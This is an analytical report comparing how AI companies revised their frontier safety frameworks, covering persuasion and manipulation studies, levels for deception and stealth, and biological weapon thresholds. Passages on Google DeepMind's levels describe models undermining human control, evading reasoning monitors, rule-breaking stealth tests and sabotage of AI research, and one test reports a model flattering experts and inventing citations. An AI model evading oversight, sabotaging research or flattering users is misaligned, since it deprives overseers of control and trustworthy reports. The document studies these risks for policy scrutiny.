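Francesco Salvi and colleagues posted the first version of another relevant experiment in March 2024, and *Nature Human Behaviour* published it in May 2025, a month after OpenAI's decision. In the published version, 900 people debated either another person or GPT-4. When GPT-4 had basic personal details about its opponent, such as age, education and political affiliation, it was more persuasive in 64 percent of the debates where the two sides were not equally persuasive. Without those details, it did about as well as a human. The finding supported OpenAI's concern that its tests missed the effects of personalisation.

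Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues later ran the largest trials, with almost 77,000 people in Britain, 19 language models and 707 political issues, and reported them in *Science* in December 2025. Extra training for persuasion increased models' persuasiveness by up to 51 percent, and better instructions by up to 27 percent. Personalisation had a much smaller effect. The methods that made models more persuasive also tended to make them less accurate.

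The same month, Hause Lin and colleagues published trials in *Nature* in which people talked to an AI that argued for a candidate in a real election. Among 2,306 Americans before the 2024 presidential election, the version arguing for Kamala Harris moved likely Trump voters about 4 points towards her on a 100-point scale. In Canada and Poland, the effects on opposition voters were around 10 points.

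Researchers have since begun to study how people's beliefs change during a conversation. *A Model of Multi-turn Human Persuadability Using Probabilistic Belief Tracing* (2026) reports a small experiment with 171 participants. AI persuaders shifted opinions more than control conversations did, whether participants debated set topics in text (32 people), topics of their own choosing (106) or set topics aloud (24). The control conversations were about other topics and involved no human persuader, so the experiment doesn't show that AI persuades better than people do.

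The later evidence makes the measurability objection weaker than it was in April 2025. Researchers can now measure changes in political opinion with large samples and proper control groups, and they can compare models and training methods. OpenAI could use such trials to set a more meaningful threshold than "country-wide change agent". However, the trials measure opinions among people who agreed to take part. A 10-point shift after a conversation with an AI doesn't show how many voters would choose to have that conversation, or how they would vote after hearing from the other side.

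None of the trials comes near the harms in OpenAI's definition, so they give critics little support on severity. Hackenburg found that extra training made a small open model about as persuasive as GPT-4o. If cheap models that anyone can download are persuasive enough, OpenAI gains less by holding back its best one, which supports its view that society has to deal with the problem. But the same result implies that tests of a model as released can badly underestimate what someone could do by retraining it. OpenAI narrowed its promise to test fine-tuned models in the same revision that removed persuasion.

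### What OpenAI has published since

OpenAI published the *o3 and o4-mini system card*, the first under version 2, the day after the new framework. Its framework assessment covers biological and chemical capability, cybersecurity and self-improvement, and concludes that neither model reached the High threshold in any of them. The assessment no longer includes a persuasion rating, so readers cannot compare these models with earlier ones that were rated Medium for persuasion.

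OpenAI promises to publish its capability evaluations for Tracked Categories and, where feasible, summaries of its findings on Research Categories. Persuasion is in neither group, so the framework does not commit OpenAI to publishing anything about it. But the company wrote that it would continue to study the "persuasive and relational capabilities" of its models, including their effects on emotional well-being and bias in its products.

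In October 2025, OpenAI released an evaluation of political bias in its models and announced that it would add emotional reliance to its standard safety tests for new models. In February it had said that its persuasion tests missed this factor, among others. It has also continued to report on influence operations that it found and shut down. These reports show how people misuse released models, but they can't show whether an unreleased model is more persuasive than the last one.

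Google DeepMind added harmful manipulation to its framework five months after OpenAI dropped persuasion. The EU's code of practice requires OpenAI and the other signatories to assess harmful manipulation, which includes using persuasion or deception to distort the beliefs of large populations or important decision-makers. OpenAI therefore still has to assess much of what it removed from the Preparedness Framework, though the public may never see the results.

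## New categories and warning levels at Google DeepMind

Google DeepMind calls its main capability thresholds Critical Capability Levels. Without safeguards, a model at one of these levels could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Each level has an earlier "alert threshold" meant to warn the company before a model reaches that level. Since version 2.0, a model that reaches a critical level for misuse has needed a safety case, an argument that safeguards have made the risk acceptable. An internal body must approve it before the model's general release.

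Google DeepMind's first framework, from May 2024, had critical levels for autonomy, biosecurity, cybersecurity and machine learning R&D (research that improves AI itself). The table lists the main changes to categories and warning levels since then, with an evidence grade for each. It doesn't include changes to the wording of the weapons, cyber and research thresholds.

| Version | Change | Effect | Grade |
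|---|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | Autonomy category removed | Looser | 3 |
| 2.0 | Biosecurity widened to chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons | Stricter | 0 |
| 2.0 | New levels for models that could deceive their overseers | Stricter | 2 |
| 3.0 | Deception levels become illustrative | Looser | 0 |
| 3.0 | Safety cases for large internal deployments | Stricter | 3 |
| 3.0 | No mention of putting development on hold | Looser | 0 |
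| 3.0 | New level for harmful manipulation | Stricter | 2, later 3 |
| 3.1 | Lower warning level for weapons | Stricter | 2 |
| 3.1 | Lower warning level for stealth | Stricter | 2 |
| 3.1 | Higher deception level removed | Looser | 0 |
| 3.1 | Internal reviews depend on risk, not scale | Mixed | 0 |
| 3.1 | Higher security standard for misuse levels | Stricter | 2 |

Anthropic explained its changes best when it loosened a rule, but Google DeepMind's notes omit three of the four changes that loosened its rules. But Google DeepMind's record-keeping has improved. Version 3.0 listed only the dates of earlier versions, whereas version 3.1 has six itemised notes on its own changes.

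### The end of the autonomy category

In version 1.0, Google DeepMind set a critical level for a model that could acquire resources on its own and use them to run copies of itself on rented hardware. The company classed this as a misuse risk. It worried that people could use such a model to cause many kinds of harm, and that a shortage of money or computers would not limit the model.

Google DeepMind removed the category in version 2.0 and explained why in a footnote. It wrote that the new section on misalignment covered most of the advanced risk. For misuse, its threat models suggested that ordinary deployment safeguards and level 2 security would be enough. The company's announcement, *Updating the Frontier Safety Framework* (2025), does not mention the removal.

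Outsiders can check the first part of this reason against the text, so it gets a 3, but the text only partly supports it. The new section covers models that can evade human oversight. A model could rent servers and copy itself for a criminal without evading its user's oversight, so it might have met the old threshold without reaching the new ones. For that case, readers have to trust threat models that Google DeepMind didn't publish with the change. The footnote calls level 2 security adequate, but the deletion left no recommended security level for such a model.

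Anthropic had downgraded the same ability four months earlier, and OpenAI did so two months later. None of the three companies cited test results in its notes.

Version 2.0 also widened the biosecurity category to cover chemical, radiological and nuclear weapons. Google DeepMind had named these as candidates in version 1.0, but it gave no reason for adding them in version 2.0, noting only that it had updated its levels and threat models. A reason would have been useful, because OpenAI demoted nuclear and radiological risks two months later and Anthropic dropped them the following year.

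### Levels for deception

Version 2.0 introduced an approach to "deceptive alignment", which Google DeepMind defined as the risk that AI systems deliberately undermine human control. The company took no position on how likely this was, but argued that the field should prepare for it. This reason is sensible but gives readers little to check, so it gets a 2.

The approach had two critical levels for instrumental reasoning, or reasoning about how to achieve a goal. Both depended on a model's situational awareness, which is its ability to work out and use details of its own deployment, and its stealth, which is its ability to get around basic oversight. A model reached Level 1 when these abilities were strong enough that, without further safeguards, its developer couldn't rule out that it would significantly undermine human control. The proposed safeguard was an automated monitor that reads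 the model's written reasoning. At Level 2, a model could undermine human control even with such a monitor in place, and Google DeepMind had no safeguard to propose.

These levels imply a sequence of safety cases. Below Level 1, a developer can argue that the model isn't capable of subverting control. At Level 1, it has to argue that the monitor would catch the model, and support this with "control evaluations", which test whether the safeguards hold against a model trying to evade them. The model reaches Level 2 when the monitor fails these tests.

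Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.0* (2025) kept both levels but labeled the section "illustrative only". It changed the description of monitoring from "an effective mitigation" in version 2.0 to "one possible mitigation", and removed the passage on control evaluations. Google DeepMind explained that its approach to misalignment was still at an early stage, but did not say that the old text had been firmer. The change therefore gets a 0, although someone who counted that explanation as a change note could give it a 2.

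The announcement *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework* (Flynn, King and Dragan, 2025) described Google DeepMind's approach to misalignment as expanded. This was partly true, because the company had added misalignment to its rules on machine learning R&D.

### Models used inside the company

In version 2.0, the critical levels for machine learning R&D covered misuse, such as a thief using a stolen model to build other powerful systems. In version 3.0, Google DeepMind added the risk that a model working on AI research might itself act against its developers' wishes. The model could do this without being released, so the company extended its safety case reviews to large internal deployments of models at these levels.

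Flynn and colleagues justified this by saying that models this capable might act without direction and that developers would probably build them into the process of making and deploying AI. The explanation gets a 3 because researchers can test whether models are able to sabotage such work, and some researchers already have. According to Google DeepMind's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), outside testers found that Gemini 3 Pro was better at sabotaging AI research than earlier Gemini models but did not consistently succeed at complex, multi-step sabotage.

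Version 3.1 changed a rule about "large scale" internal deployments to apply to "high-risk" ones, such as using a model to build security infrastructure or automate AI research. The new rule covers sensitive work by a small team, which the old rule might not have covered, but it may not cover a company-wide deployment for routine tasks. Google DeepMind's list of changes includes the new glossary, which defines the term, but not the change to the rule.

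The company also gradually dropped its language about pausing development. In version 1.0, Google DeepMind "would" pause or add further checks if safeguards weren't ready in time. In version 2.0, its response "may" involve a hold. Version 3.0 doesn't mention putting development on hold, but it still makes adequate security a condition of further development at a critical level, which could imply a hold.

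### Harmful manipulation

Version 3.0 introduced a critical level for harmful manipulation. A model reaches this level if it is manipulative enough to "systematically and substantially change beliefs and behavior in identified high stakes contexts" as people interact with it, "reasonably resulting in additional expected harm at severe scale". "Additional" means compared with a world without generative AI. Google DeepMind did not list the high-stakes contexts or quantify severe harm. It called the level exploratory and warned that the level might change substantially, because research on severe harm from manipulation was at an early stage.

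Flynn and colleagues wrote that the level builds on the company's research into how manipulation by generative AI works. They named no study in the text of the announcement, and the framework cites none on manipulation. A spokesperson told Axios that the company had developed new evaluations, including studies with human participants (*Google AI risk document spotlights risk of models resisting shutdown*, 2025).

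Two months later, in the Gemini 3 Pro report, Google DeepMind credited its threat model to a 2024 paper by Seliem El-Sayed and colleagues, who distinguished the harm of bypassing someone's reasoning from the harm that results, such as financial loss or damage to democracy. The framework focuses on the resulting harm. The September announcement scores a 2 because Google DeepMind said that research existed. The November report raises the score to a 3 because the company identified an argument that others can dispute.

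The same report describes the first published test against the new level. Google DeepMind recruited 610 people in Britain. Of these, 421 talked with a chatbot that was instructed to persuade them of a position and given a set of manipulative techniques it could use. The other 189 read flashcards with common arguments on the topic. Researchers measured how much people's opinions changed and whether they would sign a petition or donate to a related cause.

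The chatbots outperformed the flashcards on most measures. Gemini 3 Pro used manipulative techniques more often than its predecessor, Gemini 2.5 Pro, but was not significantly more effective. Google DeepMind concluded that the results did not come near the alert threshold. It gave no figure for the threshold in its account of the test, so outsiders can't check how close the results came.

In March 2026, *Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (Akbulut, Elasmar et al., 2026) reported a much larger study, which tested Gemini 3 Pro on 10,101 people in Britain, the United States and India. Participants considered a public policy, divided an imaginary sum between a safe and a risky fund, or chose between two invented food supplements. About a third read one-sided cards. The others had a conversation of at least five exchanges with a model that was secretly promoting one option. Its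 instructions were either to use manipulative tactics or to avoid deceiving anyone.

The model had the most influence in finance, where both versions were better than the cards at strengthening beliefs, reversing them and getting people to stake bonus money on their chosen strategy. It was less effective on public policy and least effective on health, where the version without manipulative instructions was worse than the cards at strengthening beliefs. The cards in the health study were unusually persuasive, which may explain part of the difference.

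In the policy conversations, 30.3 percent of the model's replies contained a manipulative tactic when it was told to manipulate, compared with 8.8 percent when it was not. Yet these instructions often did not make the model more effective. Appeals to fear and guilt were associated with less change in people's beliefs, and disparaging other groups with more. How often a model uses manipulative tactics is therefore a poor measure of their effects.

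*Protecting people from harmful manipulation* (King, 2026) presents this research as the basis for how Google DeepMind tests its models for manipulation. The company released the materials so other researchers can repeat the studies. People in India responded differently from people in Britain or the United States in 22 of 24 comparisons, so the November test, which was run only in Britain, can't show how a model would affect people everywhere.

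A deeper problem with using these studies to apply the critical level is that it requires *manipulative* capabilities, but the researchers counted everyone whose beliefs or behaviour changed, including people persuaded by good arguments. In the finance task, a conversation may simply have helped people understand the funds. And since it would be unethical to cause participants serious harm, the studies can't show whether changed beliefs would lead to harm on a severe scale. They are good evidence that researchers can measure influence over people, but they don't establish that this influence belongs in a framework for severe risks.

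The critical level is also about what a model can do, not how readily it does it. *Revisiting Frontier LLMs' Attempts to Persuade on Extreme Topics*, from the research organisation FAR.AI, reports that GPT-5.1 and Claude Opus 4.5 almost never attempted persuasion on plainly harmful topics, while Gemini's record had worsened. Because that test measures whether models attempt persuasion, a model could do badly on it and still be well below the critical level.

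OpenAI dropped persuasion from its framework five months before Google DeepMind added manipulation, though both companies thought society could do much to defend itself. OpenAI used this to argue for leaving the category out. Google DeepMind included the category but used the same point, along with the slower pace of the harm, to argue against expensive security. To tell who was right, a reader would need OpenAI's analysis of the worst plausible case and the criterion it fails, as well as a complete scenario from Google DeepMind, with estimates of how many people a model would reach, how much it would influence them and how much harm would follow. If that scenario withstood criticism and met OpenAI's definition of severe harm, OpenAI's case for exclusion on severity would fail. Until the companies publish this material, Google DeepMind's decision is easier to defend, because doing some unnecessary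 testing is better than risking leaving a serious danger untested.

### Tracked Capability Levels

Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework Version 3.1* (2026) added Tracked Capability Levels, which are thresholds for "significant but not severe" harm. One covers models that give people with low to medium resources enough help to create a material risk of a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attack causing that level of harm. The other covers stealth and situational awareness and repeats the definition of Instrumental Reasoning Level 1 almost word for word.

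A tracked level for weapons changes the severity of harm covered by the threat model, because it brings smaller attacks into the framework. Adding an alert threshold would change only the procedure, because it gives earlier notice of the same danger. Suppose a model could help someone carry out a chemical attack that killed 20 people, but nothing worse. Under version 3.0, the model would presumably have stayed below the critical level, and the framework would have required no further safeguards. Under version 3.1, the company has to assess the risk that remains after safeguards and find it acceptable before release.

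Testers therefore have another question to answer. Google DeepMind's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (October 2026) assesses the tracked and critical levels for weapons separately.

In a note added to the September 2025 announcement, Google DeepMind said that tracked levels would help it "spot and evaluate potential less extreme risks sooner". This gives a purpose but does not show that the old levels had missed anything, so it gets a 2. *Google DeepMind’s Frontier Safety Framework v3.1*, a commentary by a member of GovAI's team, welcomed the new levels but objected that the company had not explained the difference between significant and severe harm. Without that explanation, two testers could agree on what a model can do but disagree about which level it had reached.

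The commentary also called the stealth level vague and said it was unclear which evaluations would be used to apply it. Google DeepMind will probably use evaluations like those in the Gemini 3 Pro report, where it had already tested that model against nearly identical wording. In one stealth exercise, the model plays a customer support agent that can work faster by breaking rules, but loses points if an occasional check catches it. In a situational awareness exercise, it can finish a task only by noticing a limit on the length of its output and changing its own settings. Gemini 3 Pro solved one of four stealth challenges and three of eleven situational awareness challenges. The company judged this to be below Level 1, but did not say how many a model would have to solve to reach it.

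When Google DeepMind moved stealth to a tracked level, it added a requirement for periodic risk assessments that take high-risk internal use into account. The illustrative levels in version 3.0 had no formal consequences. If the risk is unacceptable, the company promises to add safeguards such as monitoring the model's reasoning. But it no longer has a level for models that can undermine human control even when a monitor is in place, which was Level 2 in version 3.0. Its note on version 3.1 records that misalignment was merged with machine learning R&D, but not that Level 2 was removed. The periodic assessments might still reveal that monitoring had stopped working, though no threshold now commits the company to checking for that.

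Version 3.1 also raised the recommended security for the weapons, cyber and manipulation levels from Security Level 2 to Security Level 2+. The new standard adds protection against insiders and well-resourced outside groups that don't work for a state. Examples include dedicated insider risk teams, round-the-clock incident response, checks of training data for tampering and simulated attacks by well-resourced adversaries.

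The only reason Google DeepMind gave was that the higher standard would protect against these attackers. It did not say why level 2 was no longer enough, so it scores 2 for its explanation. The arguments beside the three critical levels are also almost unchanged from version 3.0, where they supported the lower standard. For manipulation, Google DeepMind still argues only against costly security, although it now recommends more security. Anthropic, by contrast, had excluded sophisticated insiders from its own standard in May 2025. Google DeepMind could have improved its note by explaining why it thought insiders deserved more attention.

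## Redefining the attacker in biological and chemical thresholds

Anthropic, OpenAI and Google DeepMind all test whether their models could help someone make a biological or chemical weapon, but they have repeatedly changed how they define the attacker. The definition matters because attackers differ in what they lack. A biology student lacks laboratory skill and would need months of patient guidance, while a well-funded team of PhDs may lack only one rare kind of expertise. A model that clearly explains known procedures could greatly improve the student's chances without giving the team any new information.

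### Anthropic's definitions

Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 2.1* (2025) has two weapons thresholds. The lower one concerns people with a basic technical background. Anthropic worried that a model able to help them would greatly increase the number of people who could do damage with such weapons, and it saw no clear reason to expect defences to keep up. The higher threshold, new in that version, concerns state programmes. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0* (2026) replaced the higher threshold with one for novel weapons, which Anthropic rewrote three months later in version 3.3.

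| Threshold | Who gets help | What the model must do | Baseline | Severity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Basic weapons, 2.1 and 2.2 | People with a basic technical background | Significantly help them obtain, make or use a weapon | Online resources of 2023 | None stated |
| Non-novel weapons, 3.0 to 3.4 | The same people | Significantly help them obtain or make a weapon and use it | None stated | Serious potential for catastrophe |
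| State programmes, 2.1 and 2.2 | Moderately resourced states with expert teams | Substantially improve their weapons development | None of its own | None stated |
| Novel weapons, 3.0 to 3.2 | Threat actors such as moderately resourced, expert-backed teams | Significantly help them obtain or make a weapon and use it | None stated | "Far beyond" COVID-19 |
| Novel weapons, 3.3 and 3.4 | A well-resourced team | Replace scarce, world-leading specialists | The best AI models of 2023 | COVID-19 or worse |

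Anthropic's detailed definitions in versions 2.1 and 3.4 involve much the same people, although the labels in the second column change from states to teams, and then to richer teams. In version 2.1, Anthropic tested for the state threshold by asking whether a team with the skills of entry-level PhD biologists could come close to a world-class, state-backed weapons programme. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), which lists no change to the novel-weapons threshold since version 3.3, uses a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs as its example of a well-resourced team.

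The help the attackers must get from a model changed much more. Version 2.1 mentioned three ways a model could reach the state threshold: designing novel weapons, substantially speeding up existing processes, or dramatically lowering technical barriers. Under version 3.0, any significant help was enough. The bar has been far higher since version 3.3. The model must substitute for expertise that perhaps a few hundred people in the world have, and the team must be able to use it for everything from designing the weapon to deploying it.

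The same revision lowered the bar for severity. A weapon that could cause another COVID-19 counts under version 3.3 but did not under version 3.0, which required damage on a much larger scale. The new baseline, fixed in 2023, also makes the threshold stricter. The revision therefore loosened one part of the threshold and tightened two others, so describing it only as a narrowing or only as an improvement is incomplete.

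The public wording has always been only part of the test. In version 2.1, Anthropic said it was unsure how to choose a specific threshold for basic weapons. It kept a confidential list of capabilities that would call for stronger protections, and planned to share it with government AI safety institutes and the Frontier Model Forum, an industry group. The secrecy is justified because attackers could learn from a public list what to ask for, but it also means that Anthropic could add or remove an item without changing any text that outsiders can compare.

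### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

OpenAI and Google DeepMind both started with thresholds for novices and for experts, then gave experts less weight.

| Threshold | Who gets help | To do what | Baseline |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI beta, Medium | Existing experts | Create a weapon | Existing resources such as the internet |
| OpenAI beta, High | People with basic training, such as an introductory biology course | Create a weapon | Not specified separately |
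| OpenAI beta, High (alternative) | Experts | Develop a novel threat | None stated |
| OpenAI version 2, High | Novices with a basic relevant background | Create a known weapon | Tools of 2021 |
| OpenAI version 2, Critical | Experts | Develop a highly dangerous novel threat | None stated |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Non-experts | Develop a known biological threat | "Other means" |
| Google DeepMind 1.0 | Experts with a PhD or more | Develop a novel biological threat | None stated |
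| Google DeepMind 2.0 | Low-resourced actors | Cause mass casualties | None stated |
| Google DeepMind 3.0 | Low- to medium-resourced actors | Cause severe harm | A world without generative AI |

Under OpenAI's 2023 beta framework, a model could reach the High level by enabling an expert to develop any novel threat. Version 2 covers help for experts only at the Critical level, and only when the novel threat is highly dangerous, comparable to the pathogens American health authorities rank as most serious. A model that enables an expert to create a new but less dangerous threat therefore reaches no threshold under version 2, though it would have been too risky to release under the beta. The Medium level, since abolished, had covered help for experts with existing weapons.

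OpenAI removed most of what it had said about experts, but the new baseline makes its threshold for novices harder to erode, because the tools of 2021 stay the same while "existing resources" improve every year.

Google DeepMind ranked attackers by expertise in version 1.0 of its framework and by how much they could spend in version 2.0. A lone virologist with no money counted as an expert under version 1.0 and counts as a low-resourced actor under version 2.0, so the later thresholds still cover her. They no longer cover a well-funded programme staffed with scientists. Google DeepMind doesn't mention the removal of the expert threshold in its notes, and this change gets a 0 on the evidence grade.

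Ignoring rich attackers is reasonable mainly for known weapons, because they can hire experts instead of asking a chatbot. For novel weapons, there may be too few of the right experts to hire. Anthropic seems to have taken this view. It added its threshold for state programmes on 31 March 2025, eight weeks after Google DeepMind removed its expert level and two weeks before OpenAI weakened its own. The three companies had access to much the same research but moved in different directions within ten weeks, and none explained why its choice of attacker was better than the others'.

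Anthropic gave especially little explanation for the new threshold, describing it on its website as one of several "minor updates" that clarified when models would need protection beyond ASL-3. Adding state weapons programmes to the list of attackers is not a minor change, even though it made the policy stricter.

### One set of results, several verdicts

Two groups of published results show how much depends on the attacker.

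*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong et al., 2026) reports a randomized trial with 153 novices in a real laboratory. One group could use AI models from mid-2025, and the other had only the internet. Four people in the AI group (about 5 percent) completed a core set of tasks, compared with five (about 7 percent) in the internet-only group, a difference that was not statistically significant. The AI group did somewhat better on most of the individual tasks. The researchers estimated that the models made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, but the margin of error included no benefit.

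So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a doubling of the success rate. The trial is good evidence that these models did not turn beginners into competent laboratory workers within weeks, but weak evidence about small effects. The models are also well over a year old.

The other results concern experts. Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report summarises its tests of Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model. In an exercise designed by the consultancy Deloitte, people with PhD-level expertise used the model to plan a difficult virology project. Their plans contained 5.6 critical failures on average, and Anthropic considered 1.8 or more enough to rule out the danger it was testing for. The plans were poor, but the summary gives no score for experts working without the model, so readers can't tell how much the model improved them.

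Specialists in biosecurity and bioengineering also spent two days trying to develop ideas for novel threats with the model. They generally agreed that it made research faster and broader, and was good at summarising literature and producing many ideas. But it did not consistently offer original insights. It flattered them, invented citations and was bad at telling promising ideas from implausible ones.

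Suppose that a single hypothetical model produced both the trial result for novices and the specialists' verdict. Assume also that the weapons are severe enough for every threshold and that the choice of baseline makes no difference.

| Threshold | Attacker | Result that decides | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI version 2, High | Novices | They did no better with the model | Not reached |
| OpenAI beta, Medium | Experts | They worked faster and more broadly | Probably reached |
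| Anthropic 3.0, novel weapons | Expert-backed teams | They worked faster and more broadly | Arguable |
| Anthropic 3.3, novel weapons | A team that lacks a top specialist | The model had few original insights | Not reached |

The model and the evidence are the same in every row. A company that wanted a reassuring answer could get one by asking about novices or top specialists rather than ordinary experts.

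In its 2024 system card for o1, OpenAI judged that the model could help experts plan how to reproduce a known biological threat, which put o1 at Medium. It also judged that o1 did not enable non-experts to create biological threats, because they would still lack hands-on laboratory skills. Under version 2, whose threshold for known weapons covers only help to novices, the finding about experts would have had no consequences.

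Anthropic's February report contains a reversal of the same kind. Anthropic was highly uncertain whether its better-protected models could significantly help people with basic technical backgrounds, and treated them as though they might. Yet it judged that Opus 4.6 could not give well-resourced actors meaningful help with novel weapons. Both judgments can be right, because teaching amateurs what is already known is a different ability from showing experts something new, and a model can have either one without the other.

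The type of attacker also determines which safeguards matter. Anthropic expects non-experts to need dozens of answers over weeks or months, so it concentrates on universal jailbreaks. A jailbreak that works only once would be of little use to someone who needs help every day. An expert stuck on a single problem, however, might need only one good answer. Anthropic acknowledged that it was unsure whether short conversations could provide real help, and thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, argued that they could, because an attacker may face only a few specific obstacles. If that is right, safeguards built around novices leave expert teams with more opportunity to get useful help than the thresholds suggest.

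### The reason given for version 3.3

The only reason Anthropic gives in its log is that the new threshold will better track the threat model of concern. That reason got a 2 on the evidence grade because Anthropic doesn't say what the threat model is or how the old threshold failed to match it.

Anthropic's February Risk Report lends some support to its reason. The report compared the role of AI in a novel weapons project to that of a team of world-class experts who help generate hypotheses and design and improve the weapon. Anthropic's threshold at the time required only significant help, which a competent assistant could provide. The new wording, which refers to world-leading specialists, is clearly closer to the report's description.

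In the same report, Anthropic admitted that it had not yet developed detailed threat models of which kinds of AI help were most likely to matter, and that the danger was hard to connect to tests. That would have been a better explanation than the one in the log. If Anthropic resolved these problems between February and May, the new threshold may be the result. A sentence naming scarce expertise as the main barrier, with the reasons for thinking so, would have earned a 3. The threshold itself does call expertise "currently the primary barrier", but it doesn't give reasons for the claim. For a 4, Anthropic could have let an outside expert examine its analysis of what has held back past weapons programmes and publish a verdict.

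In its August 2026 Risk Report, Anthropic gave the change a section of its own, less than a page long, more than two months after the threshold took effect. The report's estimates of the danger are more useful for understanding the threat model. As thezvi recounts them, Anthropic breaks the catastrophe into three steps:

- Each potential threat actor has a 1 to 10 percent chance of trying to develop such a weapon.
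- Each attempt has a 1 to 10 percent chance of producing something much worse than COVID-19.
- Each success has a 5 to 20 percent chance per decade of leading to the weapon's use, whether deliberate or accidental.

Multiplying the lowest figures gives 1 in 200,000 for each actor, and multiplying the highest gives 1 in 500. Anthropic's overall range of 1 in 20,000 to 1 in 50 per decade is exactly ten times as high, so Anthropic appears to assume about ten actors.

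The definition of the attacker affects the estimate mainly through that number. If a model made the same project feasible for a hundred groups, each with the same chance of success, the upper estimate would rise to nearly one in five per decade. This is too pessimistic, since smaller groups would presumably fail more often than states. But it shows why a model that lets more teams try to build a weapon could be as dangerous as one that makes an existing team better at it.

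thezvi considers several of the estimates too low. He points out that Anthropic itself believes some of the attempts are probably under way, and the February report did cite credible evidence of secret weapons programmes. A secret programme isn't necessarily trying to surpass every past pandemic, so the two statements can be reconciled, but a 1 to 10 percent chance of an attempt does look low for a state that already has a programme and is offered a much better tool. He accepts that the overall risk is small while only a compact set of groups can make the attempt. Even at Anthropic's upper estimate, he argues, the danger is large enough to deserve great effort, and few people would disagree.

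### Whether the old threshold would have given the same answer

The August report covers Claude Mythos 5 and an internal model that Anthropic describes as somewhat more capable. Anthropic did not conclude that its models could replace the scarce expertise needed for novel weapons, according to a news story carried by Webull. It rated the risk as low but with substantial uncertainty, the same rating it gave in February under the old wording and with a weaker model.

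Anthropic would probably have decided that the threshold had not been reached even under the old wording. By February, Opus 4.6 had scored 0.60 on a test of creative biology on which people with PhDs scored 0.14. It had also passed the upper of two warning marks on three of six computational biology tasks, and experts thought it made their research faster. Anthropic still did not conclude that the model gave significant help with novel weapons, so the company was already requiring more than speed and good test scores.

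But an outsider who read version 3.0 literally could have disagreed, and the case for disagreeing grew stronger as the models improved. *CB Threat Models* summarizes Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the predecessor of Mythos 5. It reports that the model could save even experts substantial time and was notably good at combining knowledge from different fields. It lists these strengths under non-novel weapons, but they would also be useful to a team working on novel ones. thezvi wrote that Mythos 5 appeared to provide a good deal of uplift, and that Anthropic responded partly by moving the goalposts and partly by imposing very strict filters on biology.

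The requirement for damage far beyond COVID-19 gave Anthropic a way to resist that conclusion. Saving an expert time on ordinary research falls well short of helping to create the worst pandemic in history, and no published test links the two. Whether the old threshold had been crossed could therefore reasonably have been disputed. The new threshold largely settles the matter in Anthropic's favour, because time saved no longer counts, however large the saving.

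Anthropic reportedly called the change a clarification, which understates it because the change affects which models reach the threshold. A hypothetical model that halves the time a team needs to design a weapon far worse than COVID-19, but doesn't remove the need to recruit a top specialist, would arguably have reached the old threshold but doesn't reach the new one. A model that replaces the specialist, but only for weapons about as harmful as COVID-19, reaches only the new one.

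The verdict had little immediate effect. Anthropic introduced protections for both weapons thresholds with Mythos 5 even though it concluded that the model had reached only the lower one, as gentic.news' *Anthropic's CB-2 Gap Shows Biorisk* noted. Crossing the higher threshold would also require less of Anthropic than it once did. In 2025, the company expected to need a stricter set of safeguards, called ASL-4. It now plans to extend protections at least as strong as ASL-3 to more uses, identify the most worrying routes to such weapons and advise policymakers on how to detect and respond to them. The new definition will matter most if a future model meets only one of the old and new wordings and Anthropic wants to relax the filters.

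### A single route to harm

thezvi objects that the new threshold covers only the replacement of scarce experts and ignores other ways a model could help. He grants that this is a reasonable main scenario, but worries about looking at nothing else.

Under Version 2.1, a model could reach the state threshold without replacing anyone if it substantially accelerated weapons work or greatly lowered the technical barriers, but these criteria are now missing. Speed matters because a faster team can make more attempts before someone catches it, and lower barriers matter because they add teams. Neither effect depends on whether the model can do the job of a famous virologist.

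Requiring the model to help from beginning to end creates a further difficulty, because a team might be able to handle most of a project alone and need a specialist for one stage. Anthropic's list of stages includes the phrase "as relevant", so a model that supplied the missing expertise might count. But a tester could also read the threshold as covering only a model that can guide the whole project, and would then judge a model to be below the threshold even if it had removed the team's last real obstacle. Anthropic could clarify this in another footnote.

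thezvi also rejects part of the reasoning that separates the two thresholds. Anthropic assumes that well-resourced groups gain little from AI when they want a known weapon, because they could make one anyway. He replies that making a task much easier still matters, and that calling a group well-resourced amounts to defining it as one that can already do the job. This seems right as far as it goes. A state that could build a weapon in five years may not bother, and might if it took six months.

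There is still a good case for the narrower test. AI is speeding up nearly all intellectual work, so before long every capable model will significantly help every team of scientists, including the very few with terrible intentions. If every new model crosses a threshold, a developer can't use it to decide which models need special treatment. thezvi comes close to conceding this. He is not very worried by speed-ups like the 1.4-fold one in the trial with novices. He cares about extreme acceleration, around tenfold, or models that enable people to do what they otherwise couldn't.

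Testers can also check whether a model replaces a specialist by giving the same task to a recognised expert and to a less experienced team with the model, then comparing the results. "Significantly help" provides no such comparison and no obvious point at which to stop. If the need for expertise is what keeps novel weapons out of reach, removing that need would change the danger abruptly, whereas a gradual speed-up would give governments some time to react.

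These arguments justify making substitution the main test, but not the only one. Anthropic could add a second, numerical condition for extreme acceleration and say how it would estimate the speedup. It did something similar for AI research, where a model can reach the threshold either by replacing the company's researchers or by contributing to a doubling of the pace of progress. For weapons, a tenfold reduction in the time a qualified team needs would be a reasonable starting point, and would exclude the ordinary benefits of a good research assistant.

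### The attackers seen so far

Evidence about real misuse is scarce, but it doesn't point mainly to novices. CBS News reported in *Anthropic says it disrupted scientists using Claude AI for possible biological weapons* (September 2026) that Anthropic had blocked scientists whose use of its models could support weapons development. The cases appear in Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026*, which covers activity disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic warns that it chose the most notable and novel cases, so they are weak evidence of how common such users are. Amateurs may also give up sooner and attract less attention. Work that could support a weapons programme doesn't prove that anyone intended to build a weapon.

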